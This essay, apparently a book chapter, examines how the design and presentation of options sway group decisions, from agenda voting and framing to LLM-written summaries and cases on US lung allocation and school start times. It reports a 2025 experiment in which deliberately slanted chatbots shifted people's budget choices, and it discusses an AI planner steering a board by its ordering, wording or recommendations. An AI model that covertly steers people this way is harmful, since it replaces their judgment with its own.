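Even when the plans and the weights are fixed, whoever draws up the menu can affect the result through the order in which people vote. The best-known case began in a large flying club that had to choose which aircraft to buy. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, the members held strong and conflicting opinions, and one meeting was to decide by majority vote. Two members, the economist Charles Plott and Michael Levine, had a chance to shape the agenda, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

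The club adopted an agenda designed to produce one member's favourite fleet, though nobody else in the club knew this, and then chose that fleet. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, admits that the design relied on an untested theory and that he and Levine hardly knew what the other members wanted, so the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway.

After the vote, Levine and Plott (1975) sent the members a questionnaire, then ran laboratory experiments with similar preferences, adjusted to make it somewhat harder to steer a group's choice through the agenda. Participants chose among letters instead of aircraft. Each was paid an amount that depended on which letter the group chose, and knew only their own payments. When the agenda changed but the payments stayed the same, the groups chose differently. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott attribute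 the effect to how an agenda groups the alternatives for adoption or elimination.

For example, suppose that four of the nine board members in the earlier clinic voting example put the town weight at 0.56, three at 0.48 and two at 0.41. Their favourite plans are X, Y and Z respectively, and Y would beat any other plan in a head-to-head vote. Suppose also that when a question splits the remaining plans into two groups, each member votes for the group containing their favourite of those plans.

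| First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, or one of the others? Others, 6–3 | T, or one of X and Z? X and Z, 6–3 | X or Z? X, 7–2 | X |
| Y, or one of the others? Others, 6–3 | X, or one of T and Z? T and Z, 5–4 | T or Z? T, 7–2 | T |
| Y and Z, or X and T? Y and Z, 5–4 | Y or Z? Y, 7–2 | None | Y |

A chairperson could easily present the first agenda as a tidy way to structure the debate. Should both groups get the same? If not, should the board seek a compromise? If not, which side should it favour? The board then chooses X, although five of the nine members prefer Y. But Z can't win under any order, because seven members prefer each of the other plans to it.

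Members who look ahead can defeat these agendas. Under the first agenda, the five members who prefer T to X would keep T in the second vote if they saw that dropping it led to X. The five who prefer Y to T would keep Y in the first vote if they expected the later votes to end in T. This fits the older theory summarised in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, in which an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. But the paper also argues that this theory considered too few kinds of agenda, and that with the kinds real legislatures use, agendas matter even when everybody votes strategically.

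Looking ahead also requires members to know what their colleagues want. A planner that has modelled each member's past votes may predict those preferences better than the members can, which would be an advantage Plott and Levine lacked.

Conversation may be the simplest protection. A follow-up study, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), notes that the effect is clear in experiments that severely restrict what committee members can say to each other, but that nobody had yet established how far it extends beyond them. Board members who talk over lunch could discover that most of them would accept Y. The board could also vote on all six pairs of plans, so that the order of the votes can't change which plan beats which.

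### Descriptions, defaults and decoys

People's choices may also depend on how a menu describes the plans. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, 22% chose the same programme.

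In the clinics example, X leaves the countryside 21 points worse off than the present service does, and 41 points worse off than Y does. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second makes X look much harsher. If the authority runs Y as a temporary plan while people decide, a planner that describes each option as a change from the current arrangement will switch from the first comparison to the second without anyone having chosen it. The menu can show both side by side with one extra column.

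Technical labels can also make a choice look settled. Analysts called a 10% weight in American lung allocation an "inflection point", and a committee member could take that to mean that the shape of the curve alone made 10% the right weight.

A decoy is an option that nobody is meant to choose. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that adding an option clearly worse than one of the others drew people towards the better of the two. V could draw people towards Y, which gives each group ten points more than V does, and U could draw them towards Z.

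This is a problem for the attention check suggested earlier, in which the authority occasionally lists a dominated plan first. If U and Z appear on the same page, the check may lead more people to vote for Z. The authority should run such checks only on practice cases.

An AI system that talks with people about a decision has more ways to influence them than a printed menu does. In a 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 299 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot. In one task they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Some of the chatbots had a left-wing or right-wing slant. Participants who talked with a slanted chatbot moved towards its side, even when that side was opposed to their own. Knowing more about AI was only weakly linked to moving less.

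The researchers deliberately built in the slant, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary planner would sway people. But dividing a public budget is similar to what the clinic board has to do, and a member might ask the planner to "talk me through the options" the evening before the vote. The authority should keep records of those conversations, and it could compare what the planner told different members about the same plan.

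### Who disappears from a summary

Before the board votes, residents may send in hundreds of comments, and the planner will probably summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 language models do this, using 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions. A separate model, trained on ratings by 3,600 people, scores each summary from 0 to 1 on how well it represents each opinion.

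For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. By comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall score. The model that did the scoring agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), so the smaller gaps are less certain.

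The researchers then measured how far each opinion was from others on the same side or topic, to find the ones that really were unusual. The summaries represented those less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. With randomly formed groups of the same size, the gap shrank to 0.002 or less. Fewer than one in ten of the people in the two minorities belonged to both, so a villager who believes nobody shares her view is usually not the one who makes a point nobody else has made. A summary can neglect either of them, and for the clinics, neglecting the second might mean leaving out the fact that the last bus leaves at four.

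For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To measure whose speeches the summaries left out, they asked another model to reconstruct what each speaker said from the summary alone and compared the result with the original speech.

Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less accurately. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small open models favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. The summaries also tended to represent speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when the model worked from an official English translation. They tended to represent left-of-centre parties better. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no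 meaningful effect of order in its tests, perhaps because short, separate opinions are easier to handle than long speeches.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling the models to give equal attention to every speaker had no significant effect on the bias towards certain positions in the debate. Breaking the job into steps reduced it. In the better version, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings such as position, argument and proposal, then combined the material under each heading, and finally wrote the summary. The penalty for speaking a less common language mostly remained.

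Their way of measuring can catch serious mistakes that common automatic scores miss. In their example of a short debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately put the paraphrase ahead, by 0.56 to 0.50. The health authority could likewise report separate scores for how well a summary of residents' comments represented the town, the near villages and the remote villages. Newer models may do better than those in either study, and this check would show whether they do.

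### Testing the safeguards

Someone who draws up options well is what the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls an "honest broker" in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen people's choice, while an issue advocate tries to narrow it to a preferred option. A planner that cuts a thousand plans to four narrows the choice, so by Pielke's standard it has to make the cuts visible and easy to reverse.

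The authority can therefore ask for a reason for each exclusion, along with what would bring the plan back.

| Plan | Why it is off the list | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| V | Y gives each group 10 points more | New welfare estimates |
| U | Z gives the town 20 points more and the countryside 10 fewer | A town weight below 1/3 |
| T, on the three-plan list | Another plan is better at any given weight | Wanting a plan that is never far behind |

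The table helps because the reasons for excluding plans differ in strength. V is excluded whatever the weights, U is excluded only if the range of weights is right, and T is excluded only if the reader wants a plan that is best at some exact weight. But the table can't give reasons for leaving out plans that the planner never generated, so it doesn't protect people against those omissions.

Letting people add plans helps with that. Suppose a resident proposes adding an evening bus to Y, and the authority scores the new plan at 62 points for the town and 66 for the countryside. If the budget allows it, this plan beats Y, Z and T at every acceptable weight, leaving only X as a rival. But people can also add plans tactically. A supporter of Y could propose a near-copy of X with one point less for the town and one more for the countryside. The copy would survive the usual test because it beats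 X at town weights below 0.5. If each member has one vote and X's four supporters split evenly between the two versions, Y wins with three votes. Voting on pairs of plans removes most of the incentive to do this, since X and its copy no longer compete for the same votes.

Publishing the range with the reasons for each end would expose an author who used 0.52 to 0.60 without explanation. This works less well if the author has a plausible argument ready, so the authority should also publish a table showing which plans remain under other ranges. Residents could then see that X is the sole remaining plan only because the range starts above 0.506.

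Better still, residents could change the weights themselves with a slider on a web page. The page should show the scores of all the plans, because T would never appear if it showed only the best plan at each setting.

Changing the weights after seeing the plans conflicts with the earlier advice to fix the range first. The climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch give a reason for allowing it in their 2015 work on environmental assessments. They compare experts to map-makers who chart several policy pathways, with the consequences and side effects of each, and leave the choice to policymakers. They think people can't fully settle their aims in advance, because the consequences of pursuing an aim may give them reason to revise it. For example, a board member might defend a town weight of 0.6 in the abstract, then give it up on seeing that X leaves the countryside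 with 19 points.

That is a legitimate way to change one's mind, but outsiders can't distinguish it from moving the range to get a preferred plan. I would let the council revise its range after seeing the plans, provided it publishes both versions, the plans each version leaves, and a reason for the change that it would be willing to apply to the next case. It could say, for example, that it hadn't realised how hard a long drive is on people, but wanting a particular plan wouldn't be enough.

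A second menu from a different AI system can catch some errors, but the evidence on summaries suggests it would miss those the systems share. Claude favoured early speakers and the small open models favoured late ones, so comparing their summaries would reveal a problem. But all 18 models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave less room to people who saw themselves as a minority. Two summaries with that fault would agree, and the board might mistake the agreement for accuracy. So a person should read a random sample of the original comments, with extra ones from the smaller groups.

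The authority can easily vary the order by printing four versions of the menu, so that each plan comes first in one of them. If some members favour whatever they read first, this spreads the advantage evenly across the plans, though it doesn't make anyone's choice more considered. The order in which the planner reads about the plans may also affect how it describes them, so the authority should give it the plans and comments in several orders and check whether the descriptions change.

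A recommendation is the hardest part of a menu to regulate. If the planner recommends Y, some members will follow the advice to save effort, and the board's choice will be partly the planner's. If it gives no recommendation, its adjectives can still favour one plan without anyone noticing. So a planner asked not to recommend should describe every plan under the same headings and in the same units. If the board wants a recommendation, the planner should give it after the descriptions and state the judgement it rests on, for example "Y, if a point counts the same for everyone". The board could also ask for the best case for each of the four plans, written to the same length. Members would then know that all four cases were one-sided and could discount them.

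### Whether a menu can be neutral

Someone may object that this effort is pointless because no presentation is neutral. Every list has a first item and every comparison has a starting point, and if the starting point is left out, readers supply their own. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin from a similar premise in *Nudge* (2008) and conclude that whoever arranges a choice may as well arrange it to help people choose what is best by their own judgment.

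The premise seems right, but their conclusion doesn't carry over to an open choice. A cafeteria can justify putting fruit at eye level by a goal the customer would probably endorse, such as better health. The planner has no such justification for putting Y first, because the authority has no agreed standard by which Y is better than X, Z or T. Steering the board towards Y would replace the board's judgement with the planner's on the question the planner had referred to it.

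The authority can still find out whether the unavoidable slant made a difference. It can show half the residents on a panel the comparison with the present service and the other half the comparison with Y, or reverse the order of the plans for one half. It can then see whether the two halves choose differently. If both prefer Y by a wide margin, the presentation probably didn't decide the matter. If one half chooses X and the other Y, the members should see both results and discuss them before they vote again. The test needs a large enough panel, because with nine people in each half, two votes can easily change sides by chance.

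A test like this covers only the differences somebody thought to vary, and a planner biased toward a particular result could propose differences that wouldn't change it. The authority should therefore let people outside the project choose what to vary, including at least one critic from the side that expects to lose.

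## Two cases: lung transplants and school timetables

The clinic plans are invented, but public bodies have used software to map real trade-offs and then made the choice themselves. A committee used such a map to set the weights in a national scoring formula for allocating lungs in the United States. School officials in Boston and San Francisco used one to decide when lessons should start.

### Six attributes and one graph

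When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, began redesigning this ranking in 2019. Its lung committee of volunteer clinicians and patients settled on six attributes. Two are forecasts of how long the patient would live without a transplant and with one. The other four are being a child, having donated an organ, having biological traits that make a match hard to find, and the distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's, which the policy calls placement efficiency. A patient's score is the weighted sum of all six.

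The committee then needed weights. In an OPTN exercise, people compared the attributes two at a time, but their priorities differed, and the committee treated the results as one input among several. Simulations had used weights for placement efficiency as low as 6% and as high as 40%, according to the summary of a March 2021 committee meeting (OPTN, 2021).

*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard, developed by a team from MIT and OPTN's contractor, that lets a user name the results they want and then searches for weights that would produce them. Transplant committees had usually picked some weights, run an official simulation, looked for bad results and tried again. Because that simulation was slow, the team used machine learning and mathematical optimisation to make the search manageable. In one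 example, the user asked for as few deaths as possible, provided that lungs travelled a median of no more than 200 nautical miles and children under 12 got transplants at least as often as before. Within seconds the dashboard returned a set of weights and a forecast that deaths would fall from 1,077 to 932.

The team's main graph plotted deaths on the waiting list against the median distance that lungs travelled. Each dot was a policy designed to minimize deaths within a limit on distance, without widening the gaps in transplant rates between groups of patients. Deaths fell as the limit rose, but by less and less. The curve bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10%. Reducing the weight further made lungs travel farther but prevented few more deaths, and increasing it shortened journeys but raised deaths significantly. Papalexopoulos and colleagues called the bend an "inflection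 point", and the committee chose a weight of 10%.

### How far the graph settled the choice

The graph did give people enough information to reject the old policy, because some of the new policies had the same median distance and over 100 fewer deaths a year. They didn't need to decide how many miles a life is worth. The old policy was like clinic plan V, which is worse than Y for both groups.

Choosing a point on the curve did require such a view. Let $D(m)$ be the number of deaths a year when lungs travel a median of $m$ nautical miles. Somebody who would accept up to $k$ extra miles to prevent one death should keep lengthening the journeys until

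$$-D'(m) = \frac{1}{k},$$

which means until one more mile prevents only $1/k$ of a death. On a smooth curve, each value of $k$ leads to a different point. On a curve with a sharp bend, many values lead to the same point. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten extra miles before the bend prevent two deaths a year and ten extra miles after it prevent 0.2. Preventing a death costs 5 miles before the bend and 50 miles after it, so everybody whose limit lies between 5 and 50 stops at the bend. Somebody with a limit of 100 carries on.

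The committee's curve had a bend of roughly this kind, so members could disagree widely about $k$ and still agree on 10%. That made 10% a strong candidate, but not the only defensible weight. Erika Lease, who chaired the committee, also reported in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) that lower weights meant fewer deaths even below 10%, though the effect was larger above it. A member who thought that no flight cost could outweigh a life therefore had a reason to choose a lower weight.

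The MIT consultants thought the 10% point was fairly robust, because the curve bent at the same weight when they replaced distance with transport cost or with the share of organs that would have to fly. But cost and flights both depend on distance, so this is weak confirmation. Lease gave a better independent reason: a 10% weight produced the least variation in transplant rates between regions.

The curve also depended on decisions that it didn't show. No policy plotted on it could widen the existing gaps between groups, so a policy that saved ten more lives but slightly widened one gap would not have appeared. This condition may be a good one, but choosing it requires a judgement about fairness.

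So the committee still made the choice, whatever the label "inflection point" suggested. Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way, and a curve can flatten without having one. A table of deaths and miles at 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% would have shown more clearly that members were setting an exchange rate between the two.

### The error over blood type O

The forecasts also depended on the official simulation, which used data from 2009 to 2011, and they turned out to be wrong about blood type.

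Patients with type O blood can take lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs also suit patients of every other blood type. Type O patients therefore have the fewest donors and the most competition for them. The score includes points for biological disadvantage to make up for this.

At the March 2021 meeting, however, the MIT consultants reported that a high weight on biology would widen the gaps between blood types, and that the weight could be left at zero. Papalexopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern across 10,000 policies with randomly chosen weights. As the weight on biology rose, type O patients got more transplants and everybody else got fewer. Some uneasy committee members pointed out that without any priority, type O patients would have to compete with everyone else for the only lungs they could use. The committee kept a small priority, with blood type making up 5% of the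 score.

The policy took effect on 9 March 2023. Transplants for type O patients then fell, contrary to the modelling, and a check revealed an error in the simulation. On 27 September, OPTN changed how many points each blood type received, but kept blood type at 5% of the score.

Knowing which patients can take which donors' lungs was enough to make the uneasy members doubt the result, without a model. They could have asked why the simulation predicted that type O patients would do well with little or no priority. The answer might have exposed the error two years earlier.

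In October 2025 the committee compared the two years before the new policy with the two years after the September correction. OPTN (2025) reports that transplant rates rose and median waits fell for every blood type, and that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for types B and O. But types A, B and AB gained more than type O, so type O patients were better off than under the old policy but further behind everyone else. As with the clinic plans, whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the gap. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the policy's effects from those of other changes, such as the end of the pandemic.

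That August, the MIT team had returned with a model that could quickly test tens of thousands of policies, according to OPTN (2025). In October, the committee reviewed simulations in which a higher weight on blood type reduced the gaps, the reverse of the 2021 finding, while total deaths and travel stayed about the same. Some type O lungs were also going to patients of other blood types who weren't especially ill, so there was room to redirect them. The committee planned to revise the blood-type points, and two days later OPTN's Board of Directors gave it another task.

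### The Board's emergency vote

The organisations that recover donor organs sometimes skip patients on the ranked list and give a lung to someone further down. In 2024 this happened with about 15% of lungs. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found that skipping increased after the 2023 policy began. On 16 October 2025 the Board asked the committee to consider changes to simplify allocation and get staff to follow the rules again.

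HRSA's explanation was that the policy had made the lists too hard to work through. According to OPTN's (2025) summary of the committee's 30 October meeting, the first 25 patients on a typical list used to come from about 8 hospitals and now came from about 15. Each patient's hospital gets time to answer, and one member from a recovery organisation estimated that reaching the twentieth patient could take over 11 hours. Staff in a hurry might well skip to a hospital that usually accepts. HRSA added that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the policy had changed more than in the West.

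Committee members had reasons to doubt HRSA's explanation. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before staff had contacted many hospitals. A few organisations accounted for most of it, and it had recently declined without any change in policy. The explanation is still plausible, and the regional pattern supports it. A ranking also doesn't protect patients if staff ignore it. But nobody could say with confidence why staff skipped people, because HRSA itself considered the recorded reasons poor data.

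Simulations also suggested that a higher weight on placement efficiency would probably raise deaths on the waiting list and widen the gap for type O patients. The committee said it opposed any change expected to raise deaths. In 2021 a committee had accepted slightly more deaths than the lowest possible number in return for shorter journeys. By 2025 members were using that compromise as the baseline for measuring harm.

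On 7 November the Board asked for a proposal by the 20th. When the committee met on the 13th, an attendee argued that even a substantial increase in the weight would add only about two deaths per 100 years of patients' time on the list (OPTN, 2025). The chair repeated that the committee wouldn't support a policy that raised deaths. More simulations couldn't have settled that disagreement, because both sides were using the same forecast. The committee asked for simulations of three new distance scales but left out alternative scales for medical urgency because there wasn't time.

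Four days later the committee voted twice. In the first vote, twelve members recommended no change until they had more data, and OPTN (2025) records no votes for anything else. The vice chair then asked which of the three new scales members would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second scale with a weight of 15%, and three abstained. In the simulation, that option shortened journeys by about 100 nautical miles and spread the first 25 patients across 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

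On 20 November the Board adopted the 15% weight by 30 votes to 2. According to OPTN (2025), this was an emergency action, which allowed the Board to act before consulting the public. The weights of the other attributes fell in proportion. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, each of the two survival forecasts fell from 25% to 23.6%, and blood type from 5% to 4.7%. The stated aims are shorter journeys, simpler allocation and better compliance, though HRSA accepts that the change won't end skipping altogether.

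The increase from 10% to 15% understates the change, because OPTN also replaced the distance scale, as HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms. Under the old scale, a patient 1,000 nautical miles away still got about 7 of the 10 distance points. Under the committee's second scale, the same patient gets 3.75 out of 15. If the new rules follow that scale, a patient next door to the donor's hospital is now about 11 points ahead on distance instead of 3. Suppose the distant patient was 5 points ahead on the medical attributes under the old rules, enough to get the lungs. Under the new rules her medical lead would shrink to 4.7 points, and the nearby patient would get them instead.

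The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), an appeal by a patients' charity, claims that the Board went against the committee's unanimous opposition. This is accurate about the first vote but omits the second, in which nine members chose the option that the Board adopted. The Board's own summary fails to mention that twelve members had first voted for no change. Under the heading of the committee's recommendation, it reports unanimous "discomfort" and then the nine votes and three abstentions.

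The fallback vote was useful because it steered the Board away from a scale that seemed likely to lead to more deaths. But it showed only which change the members disliked least, just as the clinic board would back X over Z if Y weren't an option. Anyone who reports such a vote should also report which options the voters weren't allowed to choose.

The Board did limit its decision. The resolution requires OPTN to seek public comment within six months of the change taking effect, and the change expires after twelve months unless the Board renews or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation dates the notice to members to 7 May 2026, which would put the expiry in May 2027. The notice came more than five months after the emergency vote, so the Board would have had time for the consultation it skipped. Comments closed on 3 July. Many of those on HRSA's page repeat a letter from the foundation,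 so they are a poor guide to how widely people share its view, but their complaint about the missing consultation is fair.

An expiry date helps only if the Board has evidence by then. In November a representative of the national transplant registry warned that deaths on the waiting list are too few to show a change quickly. To judge the lung decision, a Board member asked in June 2026 for figures on skipping by organ type, but HRSA was still building that report, according to OPTN (2026).

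### Boston's unanimous vote

Teenagers tend to fall asleep late, so they lose sleep when lessons start early, and research links later starts to better health and learning. But moving every high school to a later time is expensive. A district saves money by using the same bus for several schools, which works only if the schools start at different times. A later start for one school can therefore mean an earlier start for another.

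In 2017 Boston's school district asked Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin for help. They first redesigned the bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road. Then they built an algorithm to choose start times. Delarue told K-12 Dive that under its schedule about three quarters of the district's high school students would have started at an hour better suited to their age.

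The Boston School Committee approved the new times unanimously that December. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, parents, community groups and city councillors objected strongly, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) published their account, *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, more than a year later. Its abstract ends with the unanimous approval, which it credits to their method, and doesn't mention that the district had dropped the plan. The abstract also reports a saving of $5 million a year, which is real but comes from the bus routes. Somebody who read only the abstract would reasonably think that Boston's schools had new start times.

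The committee's approval was a poor measure of success. It had the right to decide, and its members all agreed, but families would have had to rearrange work and childcare. A parent whose child must start school at 7:30 instead of 8:30 learns little from being told that the timetable is the best overall.

According to the abstract, the method also lets a district explore trade-offs between competing priorities, so Boston had the mathematics to compare timetables. But the computer took about 30 minutes to produce each new timetable, so officials testing ideas in a two-hour meeting could have seen about four results.

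### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help. A new state law barred high schools from starting before 8:30 a.m. and middle schools from starting before 8:00, and the district had until the autumn of 2022 to comply. At the time, its schools started at up to 18 different times.

Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin describe the work in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. They had concluded from Boston that people who know a school system need to explore the possibilities themselves. They also stopped looking for the best timetable and accepted good ones that wouldn't make busing too expensive. A simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, they could produce 240 in a two-hour meeting.

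The researchers reduced the possible timetables to a few thousand reasonable ones and let officials search them through a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the conditions they cared about, and the tool generated the best timetables that met them. They could repeat this as often as they liked without waiting for the researchers. Delarue and colleagues support this arrangement with a simple mathematical model of two teams that need each other's results, in which making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. They conclude that a district gains more from a better interactive tool than from a faster algorithm, though in San Francisco the tool depended on a fast algorithm.

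By April 2021 the district had chosen new times for its 133 schools. Each school starts at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and the law allowed only elementary schools to start at 7:50. Many elementary schools near each other now finish at the same time so that their teachers can train together. Transport costs fell by more than $5 million a year. In May the school district told families that the new times would begin with the return to classrooms in August (SFUSD, 2021).

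Sources differ on who used the spreadsheet. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses ten of the schools as a test problem for AI agents that discuss timetables with people. It lists principals, parents, administrators and transport staff among the spreadsheet's users, but UVA Darden and the study's abstract mention only policymakers. Parents may therefore have been much less involved with the tool than the 2026 paper implies.

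Roughly 27,000 people, including parents, took part in a survey in 2022. UVA Darden reports that the results suggested most elementary school parents and staff approved of the changes. A poster from Georgia Tech (2023) gives families' average satisfaction as 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, just above neutral. The average was 3.41 among Asian families, 2.98 among African American families and 2.90 among American Indian families.

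The researchers also limited officials' choices by including only reasonably cheap timetables in the spreadsheet. If parents would have accepted a slightly higher bus bill for much better hours, officials using the tool might never have found out. The boxes likewise covered only the conditions somebody had thought to include.

### Who was asked, and when

| Decision | Whom officials asked | When | What they asked about | How they could correct it |
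|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung weights, 2021 | The public, then the lung committee | Before the decision | Priorities, then weights | OPTN changed the blood-type points in 2023 |
| Lung distance points, 2025 | The lung committee, then the public | Committee just before the vote, public months after it | Whether to change, then which change | It expires after a year unless renewed |
| Boston start times, 2017 | The School Committee | Once there was a plan to approve | One timetable | The district withdrew it before it began |
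| San Francisco start times, 2021 | District officials, perhaps with parents | While choosing | Thousands of timetables | The district can change the times again |

In San Francisco, people tried out their own ideas before anyone asked them to approve a timetable. A principal who wants an 8:40 start may change her mind when she sees that it would push two other schools to 7:50. In Boston, people were reacting to a finished timetable. They could reject it, but that didn't show which timetable they would have accepted.

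The lung committee had a similar chance in 2021, with months to study the graph and a dashboard for testing ideas. It still accepted a mistaken forecast about type O patients. Exploring a model doesn't protect people from its errors, so OPTN also needed to watch what happened to patients and be able to change the points. In 2025 the committee had less than two weeks after the Board's request, and the Board didn't follow its advice on the most important question, whether to change anything.

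A district can move a school back to its old time next year, though this would cause more disruption. OPTN can change its formula for future patients, but it can't give type O patients the lungs they missed in the summer of 2023. That is a reason to test a lung policy more thoroughly before it starts, but the Board's emergency vote did the opposite.

None of this proves that San Francisco succeeded because of its spreadsheet. The city had a legal deadline, and its pupils were learning at home, so families already expected a new routine. The researchers had learned from Boston. Any one of these might have been enough to explain the success. Boston might also have rejected any timetable that moved so many schools. Finally, the researchers were evaluating their own method.

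The lung case has no comparison group, so nobody knows how the 2021 committee would have voted without the graph, or whether it would have chosen 8% if the analysts had circled 8%. The two cases also can't show how a machine's own pick or a tie-breaking rule would have worked, since people made the final choice in both. A better test of the spreadsheet would randomly assign a few dozen districts that have to change their start times to get either a finished proposal or the interactive tool, then count how many timetables are still in force two years later.
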